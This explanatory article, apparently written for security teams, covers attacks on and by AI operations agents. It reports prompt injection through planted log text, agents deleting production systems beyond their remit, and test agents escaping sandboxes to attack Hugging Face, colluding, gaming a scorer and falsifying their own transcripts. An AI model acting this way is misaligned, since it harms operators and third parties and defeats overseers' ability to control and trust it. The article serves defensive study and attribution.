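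The researchers also varied what triggered the agent. When Flash with GPT-4.1 ran on a schedule instead of responding to an alert, the attack succeeded in 11 of 15 trials. When an alert for repeated failed logins triggered the agent, the attack succeeded in all ten trials. The failed-login test is the closest to a SOC's work, but it covered only the social network.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are old models by late 2026, so the 90% figure shouldn't be applied to current agents. In Shah's tests, GPT-4o ran the planted command in 52.5% of trials and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. However, Sonnet ran other dangerous commands in 19% of the trials with planted text and in none of the 50 trials with harmless logs, so the planted text apparently still affected its behaviour. Shah identified dangerous commands by matching patterns that he hadn't validated, so the 19% is approximate.

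### Why filters missed the false diagnoses

Pasquini and colleagues ran three prompt-injection filters on every line the agent received. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught none of the planted diagnoses. DataSentinel, a filter from academic research, caught 15%. None of the three flagged a harmless line.

The filters are designed to detect attempts to override the agent's task, and a false diagnosis doesn't contain one. The researchers also point out that the filters were trained mainly on ordinary prose, which looks different from log entries. A better-trained filter would still have difficulty, because the sentence "this server is too old for the encryption settings" is true of some servers and false of others. The filter would need information about the server to tell which, but it receives only that one line.

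### AIOpsShield: replacing what outsiders write

The researchers' own defence, AIOpsShield, doesn't try to judge the text. It removes everything that an outsider could have written before the agent reads the telemetry. This requires a list of the affected fields, which it builds before the agent goes into use:

1. AIOpsDoom's own components send failing requests to the application, with a harmless unique marker in place of the planted text.
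2. A program searches all the logs, metrics and traces for the marker, including slightly altered or encoded copies.
3. Every field that contains the marker counts as untrusted.
4. A language model writes a pattern for each kind of loosely structured log entry, so that software can separate the untrusted field from the rest. For strictly structured records, ordinary code does this.

During operation, AIOpsShield replaces each untrusted value with a neutral label. A log entry for a failed login might contain "User#12" in place of a paragraph about encryption that the visitor had typed. The same value always gets the same label. People can still read the original entry, because AIOpsShield changes only the agent's copy.

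The setup produced 84 patterns for the social network, 132 for the shop and 12 for the hotel system. The researchers then repeated the attacks, and none succeeded. This test couldn't reveal every gap, though, because the same tool found the fields and carried out the attacks, so it would probably miss the same fields both times. Attacks by a team that hadn't seen the list of fields would be a harder test.

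To measure AIOpsShield's effect on normal work, the researchers ran Flash with GPT-4.1 on twelve tasks with no attack, three times each with the defence and three times each without it. Flash succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it. It failed five of the tasks every time in both conditions, so those tasks couldn't have shown any harm from the defence. All twelve tasks involved either a missing database user or a wrong network port, and an agent can diagnose both faults without needing anything a visitor typed.

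Some faults do depend on visitors' text. If an upload service crashes whenever a file name contains a certain character, the file name is the main clue, and AIOpsShield would hide it. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that a different kind of sanitisation, which strips punctuation that an attacker could use to imitate the structure of the data, greatly reduced usefulness. Web addresses and file paths contain the same punctuation, so removing it damages them. These results are compatible with AIOpsShield's because the tasks differed in how much they relied on untrusted text.

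### What the labels hide from a SOC

In security work, the text a visitor enters is often the evidence of an attack. For example, an intruder might type a database command into the surname field of a web form, and the log would record it. After AIOpsShield replaces the command with "Surname#7", a SOC agent can't tell the attack from a genuine surname.

The agent could still recognise other attacks. If an intruder tried one common password on 400 accounts with the same browser name, the agent would see 400 user labels and one repeated browser label. It couldn't tell, however, whether the usernames matched the company's staff list.

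A SOC could recover some of the lost information by having a conventional program examine the original value and report a fact about it to the agent. From "Surname#7 (contains database syntax)", the agent would learn what it needs without seeing the intruder's wording. The program would report only what its developers had thought to check, so an analyst would still have to read the original in unusual cases. Audit records can help the analyst find it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends that these records hold identifiers, labels and hashes (short fingerprints that reveal any change to the data), with pointers to the full content, which is expensive to log at scale.

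Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge other gaps in AIOpsShield. Some telemetry has no structure that a pattern can capture, and an automatically written pattern may be wrong, so they suggest that people check the patterns. The defence doesn't cover other ways of attacking the agent, such as through a malicious tool it uses. A SOC would also need to repeat the setup after software updates, because a new version may log visitors' text in new places.

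Replacing text also doesn't change the numbers in the telemetry. An outsider can still cause thousands of errors, and an agent that sees those errors may choose a poor repair even without the planted explanation.

### Human approval of an ordinary-looking fix

An obvious further defence is to have a person approve each repair, but the attack is designed to get past a reviewer by making the planted fix resemble routine maintenance. Pasquini and colleagues argue that details the agent adds, such as the correct version number, make a reviewer less likely to notice the attack, but they didn't test this with people.

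Suppose, based on the run described earlier, that an on-call engineer receives a request from the agent at 2 a.m. The agent reports that the site is returning many "page not found" errors because the server software is too old for the encryption settings. It asks to add a software source and upgrade the server software. The engineer confirms that the errors are real and the version number is correct. Upgrading is a common repair, so she approves the request.

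Both of her checks were accurate, but neither tested whether the old software had caused the errors. It almost certainly hadn't, because a browser and a server set up encryption before they exchange any pages. A server that failed at that step normally couldn't send a "page not found" reply. An engineer who thought about this would reject the request.

An approval screen that marked where each field of the log entry came from would help the engineer notice a technical explanation where a username should be. The screen could also show that the company had never used this software source before.

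An attacker who can try repeatedly could still get a harmful repair approved. If the agent proposes the repair in 90% of attempts and engineers reject 80% of those proposals, each attempt has an 18% chance of success (0.9 × 0.2). Over five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.82⁵, or about 63%. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, because an engineer would be on guard after recognising an attack, though not after rejecting what looked like just another wrong diagnosis. A rejected repair whose only justification came from a visitor's text should therefore go to the SOC as a possible attack.

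Telling an agent only to investigate makes human approval of its fixes more important. When Shah instructed eight models not to carry out any fixes, seven ran the planted command in fewer than 2% of trials, and the eighth, Llama 3.3 70B, ran it in 30%. But he counted only the commands the models ran, not the fixes they recommended, so some planted fixes could still have reached a person for approval.

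### Cross-checking against a second source

Another defence is to compare the suspicious telemetry with a second source. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a paper on agents that run networks and IT systems, proposes a test of whether metrics, traces and logs are consistent. It accepts them if

d(metrics, traces, logs) ≤ δ

where d measures how much the three disagree and δ is a limit that engineers set using clean data. The paper also cautions that related sources can agree and still be wrong, which is what would happen in the engineer's case. The figures here are made up.

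| Source | What it records during the attack | Can an outsider influence it? |
|---|---|---|
| Web server log | 120 errors a minute, and the false explanation | Yes, by sending requests |
| Request traces | 118 errors a minute | Yes, with the same requests |
| Error counter | 121 errors a minute | Yes, with the same requests |
| The company's own test of 20 real pages | All 20 load normally | Only by disrupting the site |
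| Record of approved changes | No change to the server or its encryption for six weeks | No |

If d is the gap between the highest and lowest error counts divided by the highest, then d is 3 ÷ 121, or about 2.5%. With δ at 10%, the first three sources pass the test. They agree because the same requests produced all three, so their agreement is not evidence for the explanation in the log.

The last two sources are more useful. If old server software were breaking encrypted connections, the company's own test should fail too. But all 20 real pages load, so the errors probably come from requests for pages that don't exist. The change record is weaker evidence, because an encryption problem can start without a change on the server, for example when browsers drop support for an old standard.

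Checking who is causing the errors also helps. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking whether a single source accounts for a disproportionate share of the results an agent relies on. If 115 of the 120 errors came from one network address that had never loaded a real page, the agent should suspect that visitor before it suspects a fault in the server. An attacker can evade this check by spreading the requests over many addresses.

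Cross-checking needs at least one independent source, meaning one the attacker can't write to. *HunterAgent* (2026) tests a system that reconstructs intrusions from telemetry. In one test, an intruder deletes up to half of the records of new programs from one Windows source but leaves a second source intact. The system missed more of the intrusion but didn't invent more steps. Unlike AIOpsDoom's outsider, this intruder already controls a computer. If the intruder could also alter the second source, the system would have nothing reliable to compare.

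A second agent isn't an independent source if it reads the same telemetry. In *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026), a cautious decision program challenges a more aggressive one, and their disagreement helps determine when a person should step in. This could catch a hasty decision, but the two programs may agree if both rely on the planted record.

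An attacker can also defeat the check on whether a repair worked. *SREGym* found that noise harmed repairs less than diagnoses, because agents tended to recover from wrong hypotheses by validating their own work. But an attacker who is causing the errors by sending requests can stop once the repair is in place. The error count then returns to normal, and a postcondition such as "fewer than ten errors a minute" is met even though the repair fixed nothing.

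A safer test would be to apply the repair to an isolated copy of the server and send it the same failing requests. In the engineer's case, the pages would still be missing after the upgrade, and the live server would not have contacted the attacker's software source.

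## Amazon's Kiro, December 2025: deciding whether an agent caused the incident

An AI agent can choose a harmful repair even when no attacker has misled it, and people may then disagree about whether the agent was to blame. In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending on Amazon's cloud, failed in one region in mainland China, reportedly for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had chosen to delete and recreate an environment. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls. Kiro isn't a security tool, but a SOC also has to work out whether an agent was to blame when something breaks soon after the agent has made a change.

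### Two accounts of the outage

The Financial Times published its report on 19 February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and the agent decided it was best to delete and rebuild the environment. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer who ran them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

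Amazon replied the next day that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. It called the event "extremely limited" and said it affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon also said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence. Amazon told CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action.

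The two sides also disagree about a second incident. Employees told the newspaper that another Amazon AI tool had played a part in it. Amazon denied that the incident affected AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in the company.

The accounts of the December outage conflict less than the headlines suggest. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. Amazon's statement contains no timeline or list of commands, and the postmortem that the Financial Times mentions is internal. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) gives 15 December as an approximate date because the press reports give only "mid-December".

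### Who acted, what allowed it and what would have stopped it

Much of the dispute comes from using the word "cause" for three different things.

| Question | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what made the change? | Kiro, which chose to delete and recreate the environment | AI tools were involved, but Amazon doesn't specify what they did |
| What permitted it? | Kiro had the engineer's permissions and needed no second approval | A misconfigured role gave the engineer broader permissions than expected |
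| What would have prevented it? | The second approval that AWS normally requires | Correct access controls, and the peer review it added afterwards |

Amazon's argument that any tool could have done the same answers the second question, whether permissions allowed the action. If a SOC's analysts and agents share a role that can delete detection rules, knowing that any of them could have deleted a rule doesn't tell the SOC who did. Proof that Kiro chose the deletion in Amazon's incident wouldn't excuse the role that allowed it either.

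The agent's choice could still matter a great deal, because agents and people may use the same permission differently. Suppose an engineer would choose deletion in one of 1,000 repairs and an agent in one of 50. Over 500 repairs with the same access fault, the expected number of deletions is 0.5 with engineers and ten with agents. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. A company can test that only if its logs record whether an agent or an engineer made each change.

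Kiro asks for authorisation by default, so either the engineer approved the deletion or someone had configured Kiro to act without asking, in which case perhaps nobody saw the proposal. The public record also doesn't show which of these happened. One AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which fits the second possibility better, but a log of each authorisation request and its answer would settle the matter.

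### What Amazon changed

Amazon says it responded to the December outage with several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Decoder argues that adding these only afterwards fits poorly with the claim of simple user error. That argument is weak, because a company would have good reason to add peer review after a purely human mistake too. The rule restricts the access that allowed the change, so it is little evidence of whether a person or an agent made it.

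A second dispute followed in March 2026, after outages on Amazon's shopping site. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, relays a report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools and said the outages didn't involve AWS. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites a Financial Times report that an internal document originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, and that someone removed the reference before the meeting to discuss it.

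Amazon does appear to have tightened its rules for critical retail software. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes internal documents that require extra approvals and documentation for changes to about 335 systems over three months. This is compatible with Amazon's denial, since the rules apply to all critical changes, whether or not AI was involved.

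Requiring human approval is more practical when an agent rarely changes anything. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), published in August by a developer on the Kiro team, describes an agent that investigates alarms in the service behind Kiro. Of its tool calls, 96.9% only read data, and the team can make the rest, about 31 in every 1,000, wait for a person's approval. The percentage doesn't show how harmful those calls could be.

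### A separate identity for each agent

When an agent uses an engineer's credentials, the log records everything the agent does under the engineer's name. Suppose an analyst runs an agent under her own login while she investigates the Singapore case, and the wrong account is disabled at 9.52. The log shows her name whether she or the agent did it. She may remember that she didn't do it, but the SOC has only her memory as evidence.

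Sharing credentials has other costs:

- The SOC can't give the agent fewer permissions than the analyst has.
- It can't cut off the agent without also locking out the analyst.
- If the agent proposes a change and the analyst approves it, the log shows one person doing both.

A separate identity removes these problems if the log also records who the agent was working for, as in "containment agent 3, for analyst Shah-Lewis, ticket 4821". Each running copy of an agent needs its own identity so that an investigator can tell which one acted. The log should include the versions of the model and its instructions too, since an update to either can change the agent's behaviour without changing its name.

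Cloud providers are starting to supply such identities. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* reports that AWS previewed them, along with rule checks for agents, at its annual conference in December 2026.

However, the identity recorded in a log doesn't show what advice led to the change. Amazon says that in one of the March outages, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The log of that change could correctly name the engineer and still omit the AI tool's role. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" because its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have, again treating what permitted the damage as the whole cause. To trace an error like this, the company would need a change record that includes the advice and the wiki page behind it.

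### The request behind the change

A change record should also link to the request that led to the change, so that a reviewer can tell whether the agent misread a clear request or acted on an ambiguous one. Suppose an analyst asks an agent to isolate "the infected laptop in accounts" when the department has two suspicious laptops, and the agent isolates the clean one. If the record contains only the isolation, the agent looks careless. With the request, a reviewer can see that the analyst didn't specify which laptop, and that the agent guessed when it could have asked.

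Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, measured how often agents guess. They set up 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old code branches or silencing a known alert, and worded each one in 32 ways. The wordings varied in how clearly they stated the action and the target, and in how far a mistake could spread. For each task, they listed what the agent should change and what it should leave alone. A program then compared the system before and after each run and checked the changes against those lists, so the agent's own report of success didn't count.

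Agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the combination of agent and model. In those runs, they changed the wrong object, went further than necessary, or both. Describing the system as shared or live barely reduced their willingness to act.

These rates don't estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary work, because only one of the 32 wordings was fully explicit and the researchers switched off the prompts that ask a person for confirmation. A SOC can still use the method by listing the devices and accounts a request covers and having a program compare that list with what changed.

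### An explanation written afterwards

A deletion at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, shows how far asking an agent why it acted can help settle attribution. Founder Jer Crane wrote a first-hand account about 30 hours after the deletion, and nobody in it disputes which actor made the change.

Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* reports that on 24 April 2026 the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment (a test copy of a live system) when it found that some credentials didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems, with a single command that used an access token from an unrelated file. Nine seconds later, the live database and the backups, which Railway kept in the same volume,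 were gone. The latest backup elsewhere was three months old. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the company eventually recovered its data.

A separate identity for the agent wouldn't have been enough here. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete storage. Anyone holding the token could delete storage, so Railway's system received a valid command from a valid token. A token restricted to domains would have stopped the deletion, as would a confirmation step that the agent couldn't complete by itself.

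When Crane asked the agent for its reasons, it wrote that it had guessed without checking and had broken the rules in its instructions. The model wrote this explanation, which Crane calls a confession, after the deletion and in answer to someone who already considered the deletion a mistake. A language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not that explanation describes what led to the action. Investigators can still compare parts of the explanation with records.

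| Statement in the agent's explanation | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| Nobody had asked it to delete anything | The conversation before the deletion |
| It hadn't read Railway's documentation | The log of pages and files it opened |
| Its instructions prohibited destructive commands | The instructions in force at the time |
| It had assumed that the deletion would affect only staging | No direct evidence, though a reason logged before the command would help |

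A reason written before the action is better evidence than one written afterwards, because the agent can't fit it to an outcome that hasn't happened yet. It may still not be the real reason, but a program can compare it with the command. If the agent had first written "delete an unused staging volume", looking up the volume's number would have shown that the live system depended on it, and the program could have blocked the deletion.

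Even when people agree that an agent took the action, as they do with PocketOS, they draw different lessons from the incident. Ji and colleagues attribute it to unclear scope, because the instruction didn't confine the agent to staging. Crane blames Cursor's safeguards, Railway's unrestricted tokens and the placement of the backups, and notes that the agent already had written rules against destructive actions. He has a stake in who is blamed, since he had contacted lawyers and his company had left the token in a file. But he is probably right that restricting the token would have been more reliable than rewording the instruction, because the restriction works even when the model fails to follow its instructions.

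### What changed just before?

Many outages have no record as clear as PocketOS's, so engineers often begin by checking what changed just before the outage. This works well when changes are rare, but an agent can make so many that one of them precedes almost any incident by chance.

If an agent makes n changes a day at random times, the probability that at least one falls in the w minutes before an unrelated incident is

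P = 1 − e^(−nw/1440)

where 1,440 is the number of minutes in a day.

| Agent changes a day | Chance of one in the previous 10 minutes | Chance of one in the previous hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3% | 15% |
| 20 | 13% | 57% |
| 200 | 75% | Over 99.9% |

With 200 changes a day, three-quarters of the incidents that the agent had nothing to do with would therefore look suspicious. Suppose the agent causes one incident in ten, always within ten minutes of making a change. Finding a recent change then raises the probability that the agent is responsible from 10% to 46% at 20 changes a day, but only to 13% at 200.

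Counting only changes to the system that failed makes timing more informative. If the 200 daily changes are spread evenly over 50 systems, each system gets four a day, and the chance of a coincidence within ten minutes drops to 3%. However, this count could miss changes to other systems that the failed one depends on.

Real changes aren't randomly timed, especially a repair agent's, because faults prompt it to act. A server might start failing at 9.40, an alarm might trigger the agent at 9.44, and the agent might restart something at 9.45. If the SOC dates the incident from the first customer complaint at 9.50, the restart appears to have caused it. Investigators should therefore date the incident from the earliest abnormal reading, which may require searching back through the telemetry. They can also miss a change that did cause an incident if its effects appear much later. For example,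 an agent might disable an account that a payroll program uses once a month, and nobody notices until payday.

### Comparison, pausing and replay

Comparing the systems an agent changed with those it left alone can rule out some coincidences, but it can mislead if the two groups already differed. Suppose an agent changes a network setting on 40 of 200 laptops, and the next day 12 of those 40 (30%) lose their connection, compared with eight of the other 160 (5%). This gap suggests that the change caused failures, unless the agent chose those 40 because they were already unreliable. If ten of them had also lost their connection the day before, the change can account for at most about two more failures, which could easily be chance. Choosing at random which laptops get the change first would avoid this problem.

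According to Amazon, the Cost Explorer outage didn't affect the other 38 regions, which makes a fault common to every region unlikely. But comparing regions doesn't help determine whether the cause was Kiro's action, an engineer's, or some other local failure.

When a problem keeps recurring, the SOC can pause the agent, much as AWS disabled failover in October 2025. The pause has to be long enough to help show whether the agent is the cause. If faults occur at random three times a day on average, a four-hour pause has a 61% chance of being fault-free even if the agent isn't causing them. For a full day, that chance falls to 5%. People also tend to pause an agent when problems are at their worst, and problems often ease after that anyway. Several pauses at randomly chosen times therefore give stronger evidence than one pause during a crisis.

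Neither method helps much with a single deletion that has already happened. Replay can help if the SOC saved enough of the earlier state to rebuild it in two isolated copies. Engineers run the agent's exact commands on one copy and not on the other. If only the first copy fails, the commands were enough to cause the failure under those conditions. Copies without live traffic may not reproduce a race condition or a fault that depends on load.

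Rerunning the agent from the same starting point addresses the separate question of whether it tends to make that choice. Language models can respond differently each time, so one run isn't enough. Even if the agent avoids the deletion in all ten of ten runs, the results are compatible with a true deletion rate of up to about 26%.

Engineers could use replay to examine each part of the dispute over the Cost Explorer outage. They could run the logged commands on a copy to see whether they take the service down. They could also give Kiro the original request several times, count how often it tries to delete the environment, and then repeat those runs with the engineer's role configured correctly. If Kiro still tries to delete the environment but the role blocks it, the Financial Times' sources were right about the agent's choice, and Amazon was right that proper access controls would have prevented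 the outage.

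## OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026: tracing an attack to one's own agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI took nine days to find out that the agents were its own, whereas Amazon knew that the Cost Explorer outage had started inside Amazon. Hugging Face had detected the intruder but couldn't identify it, and OpenAI hadn't connected its own detailed records of the agents' work with a break-in.

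The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI runs it in isolated sandboxes and switches off some safeguards to measure the most a model can do. OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release, and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol, which its customers also use. The agents escaped the sandboxes, and between 11 and 13 July they entered parts of Hugging Face's production systems, looking for material about the test.

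### Half the evidence on each side

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It uses a language model to sort its security telemetry, and according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), several signals combined to expose the break-in. SANS, summarising a paper on the attack, notes that each of the early probes had fallen below the threshold for escalation. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The attack began on a Saturday, so weekend cover may have been a weak point.

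| Date (2026) | What came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules | Testing continues |
| 27 June | OpenAI's monitoring tool reports a port sweep, a scan for open services on a network | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that someone has administrator control of an internal software store | OpenAI rebuilds the store and resumes testing on 7 July |
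| 13 July | Hugging Face has detected the intruder | It cuts off the intruder's access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes its disclosure | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its data are affected |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool reports unusual identity requests | OpenAI begins stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | The two companies find matching evidence | OpenAI tells Hugging Face, and the public the next day |

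Hugging Face could see from its logs what had happened on its own machines, but not who the attacker was. The agents had worked through a third party's machine, so tracing the attack back one step led only to another victim. While shutting the intruder out, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from that machine, but when it disclosed the attack, it still didn't know which model the agents ran on.

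OpenAI had transcripts of its agents' actions and the reasoning they wrote as they acted, but its report records no alert about the attack on Hugging Face itself. The alert on 19 July concerned later activity inside OpenAI's own systems, and at first nothing linked it to Hugging Face.

### How the two investigations met

While following up that alert, OpenAI's responders found an outside storage account where the agents had kept files. The files included Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them, and that its own investigation had turned up the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says OpenAI realised its own agents were behind the attack when it learned that the credentials were already cancelled.

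A shared credential is weak evidence by itself that two incidents are the same if it had leaked on the internet, because two unrelated attackers could both find it. Suppose, using made-up figures, that a responder starts with a 1% chance that the incidents are the same. If a shared credential turns up 90% of the time when they are the same and 5% of the time when they aren't, finding one raises the chance to about 15%. If a shared storage account turns up 90% of the time when they are the same and 0.5% of the time when they aren't, finding that as well raises the chance to 97%. The calculation assumes that the two clues are independent, but it shows why OpenAI needed Hugging Face's information.

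The server name also did not by itself prove where the attack came from, because a name in an attacker's files can belong to the source of the attack, a relay or another target. OpenAI's server was partly a target itself, since the agents had taken control of it.

### Why a SOC looks for outsiders first

OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face was about whether OpenAI might be a victim. Its report dates this contact to 17 July, while Willison dates it to 16 July. By then Hugging Face had published what was attacked, on which weekend, and that the attacker was an autonomous system apparently built on a security research tool. OpenAI had been running a great many agents on security tests that weekend and had found one of its servers compromised a week earlier. It could have searched its records for agents that had contacted Hugging Face.

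This is easier to see in hindsight. Most intrusions a SOC handles come from outside, and its tools and habits reflect that. Hugging Face suggested in its disclosure that the attacker had used either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted model that anyone could download. Neither explanation would have prompted a developer to check its own tests.

Agents on a security test are also hard to judge because they are supposed to attack systems. On 27 June, responders correctly traced the port sweep to ExploitGym and saw that its agents were using the software store as a message board and as a route into the network. Knowing the source probably made the alert seem less serious, but responders still had to check whether the test allowed any of this. A SOC should close an alert about its own agents only after comparing the activity with a written list of the systems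 the test may touch.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response. One problem was that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand its importance, though one team had seen it in May and responders had seen it in June.

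The most informative records were the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes while working out what to do. Many of the agents that joined the attack wrote there that doing so was outside their task, but nobody was reading these records at the time. OpenAI already had software that monitored chains of thought, but used it mainly for its internal coding agents and not for research tests.

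### Reconstructing 1,200 agents

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports who had done what. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

The figure of 70,000 messages and files comes from a copy of the agents' main message board. The copy held about 20 million entries. The agents had begun their messages with "zz" so that they would appear first in a reverse-alphabetical list, and the researchers used this prefix to select 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. After reassembling the fragments, they had about 6,000 files and 63,000 messages. A few thousand more items that they could not fully classify bring the total to over 70,000.

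To find the agents, OpenAI searched its ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the board's location followed by "zz". The search found 1,196 transcripts, which fits the estimate of roughly 1,200 participants. A smaller set that OpenAI had collected earlier brought the total to about 1,300. The researchers checked for gaps by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, although parts of many transcripts were missing.

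The figure of 700 attackers is less exact, because it depends on what counts as taking part. By the afternoon of 11 July nearly every agent active on the board had joined the attack, but some may have helped only briefly. The order of events is also approximate, because the transcripts had no times for individual actions. The researchers estimated these times and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

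Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from the target's side. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face extracted these actions from logs it had recovered from the outside machine and matched them with its own platform logs.

| | Hugging Face | Wijk and colleagues |
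|---|---|---|
| Main records | Recovered agent logs and its own platform logs | Agent transcripts and the message board |
| Best at showing | What the agents did to Hugging Face | How they cooperated and what reasons they wrote down |
| Apparent motive | To steal the test's solutions | Mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked |
| Model used for analysis | GLM-5.2, on its own servers | GPT-5.6 Sol, supplied by OpenAI |

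The two sides disagree about motive because they had different evidence. Hugging Face could see that the only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets that seemed related to the test, so it sensibly guessed that they were trying to steal the answers. But the transcripts show that many agents had already concluded that their task was impossible and were looking for a way to fool the scorer.

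Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. It advises other defenders to have such a model tested and ready before an incident. Running the model themselves also keeps stolen credentials from leaving their systems.

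### How far the records can be trusted

Some of the agents had falsified their own transcripts by making the record show one command while another ran. In one case, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All were small experiments, and the agents' written reasoning was about deceiving the automated scorer, not people.

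OpenAI, however, reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two findings may cover different runs, but Wijk and colleagues found the false output in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. A SOC should therefore not treat an agent's transcript as independent evidence if the agent can reach the software that records it.

The message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control to edit or delete messages. The researchers saw failed attempts at deletion and consider a serious alteration unlikely, but they couldn't rule it out. On 19 July, agents also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. They did so after the tool had raised its alert and almost three hours before responders began to stop the tests. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used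 those credentials against the tool.

Hugging Face's logs are valuable here because a company other than OpenAI kept them. An agent that faked a command in its transcript would also have had to change the matching entry at Hugging Face to avoid a contradiction. The agents had broken into both companies, so this was possible, but much harder than changing one record.

A weakness of the analysis is that it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues had too much text to read themselves, so they used Sol to search it. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The researchers noticed no deliberate deception but aren't confident that they would have detected it. Giving a sample of the transcripts to another developer's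 model would have been a useful check.

### Watching what leaves the network

A SOC that treats its own agents as possible attackers has to monitor outgoing traffic as closely as incoming traffic. Volume alone won't reveal much. Suppose an AI company downloads from Hugging Face 50,000 times in a normal weekend. An extra 500 requests from escaped agents would raise the total by 1%, too little to trigger any sensible alarm. But if the SOC counts only requests from tests that should have no internet access, the count rises from zero to 500.

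That count requires knowing which agent made each request. Agents often connect to outside systems through a shared service, and a firewall then records the service as the source. To trace a request to an agent, the SOC needs the service's own log, with a separate identity for each agent. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends monitoring the accounts that programs use and giving them short-lived credentials with few permissions.

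SANS also recommends planting fake credentials and systems. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a fake password, so a single use is a strong signal even if every other step looks ordinary. The agents in this case readily collected credentials and shared them on the board, so one planted password could have exposed many of the agents.

### Reports from outside

Hugging Face couldn't warn OpenAI privately because it didn't know that OpenAI was involved, so it told the police and the public. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were behind the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The public disclosure gave OpenAI something to compare its findings with. Without the disclosure, OpenAI would still have discovered the stolen credentials and probably contacted Hugging Face, but only because of an alert about something else.

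A company that runs agents should give outsiders an address for reporting suspicious activity, and someone who can search the agents' records has to read the reports. Useful reports contain exact times, source addresses and account names. When another company discloses an attack, the SOC can also search its own outgoing traffic for that company's name and the dates of the attack, without waiting for a report.

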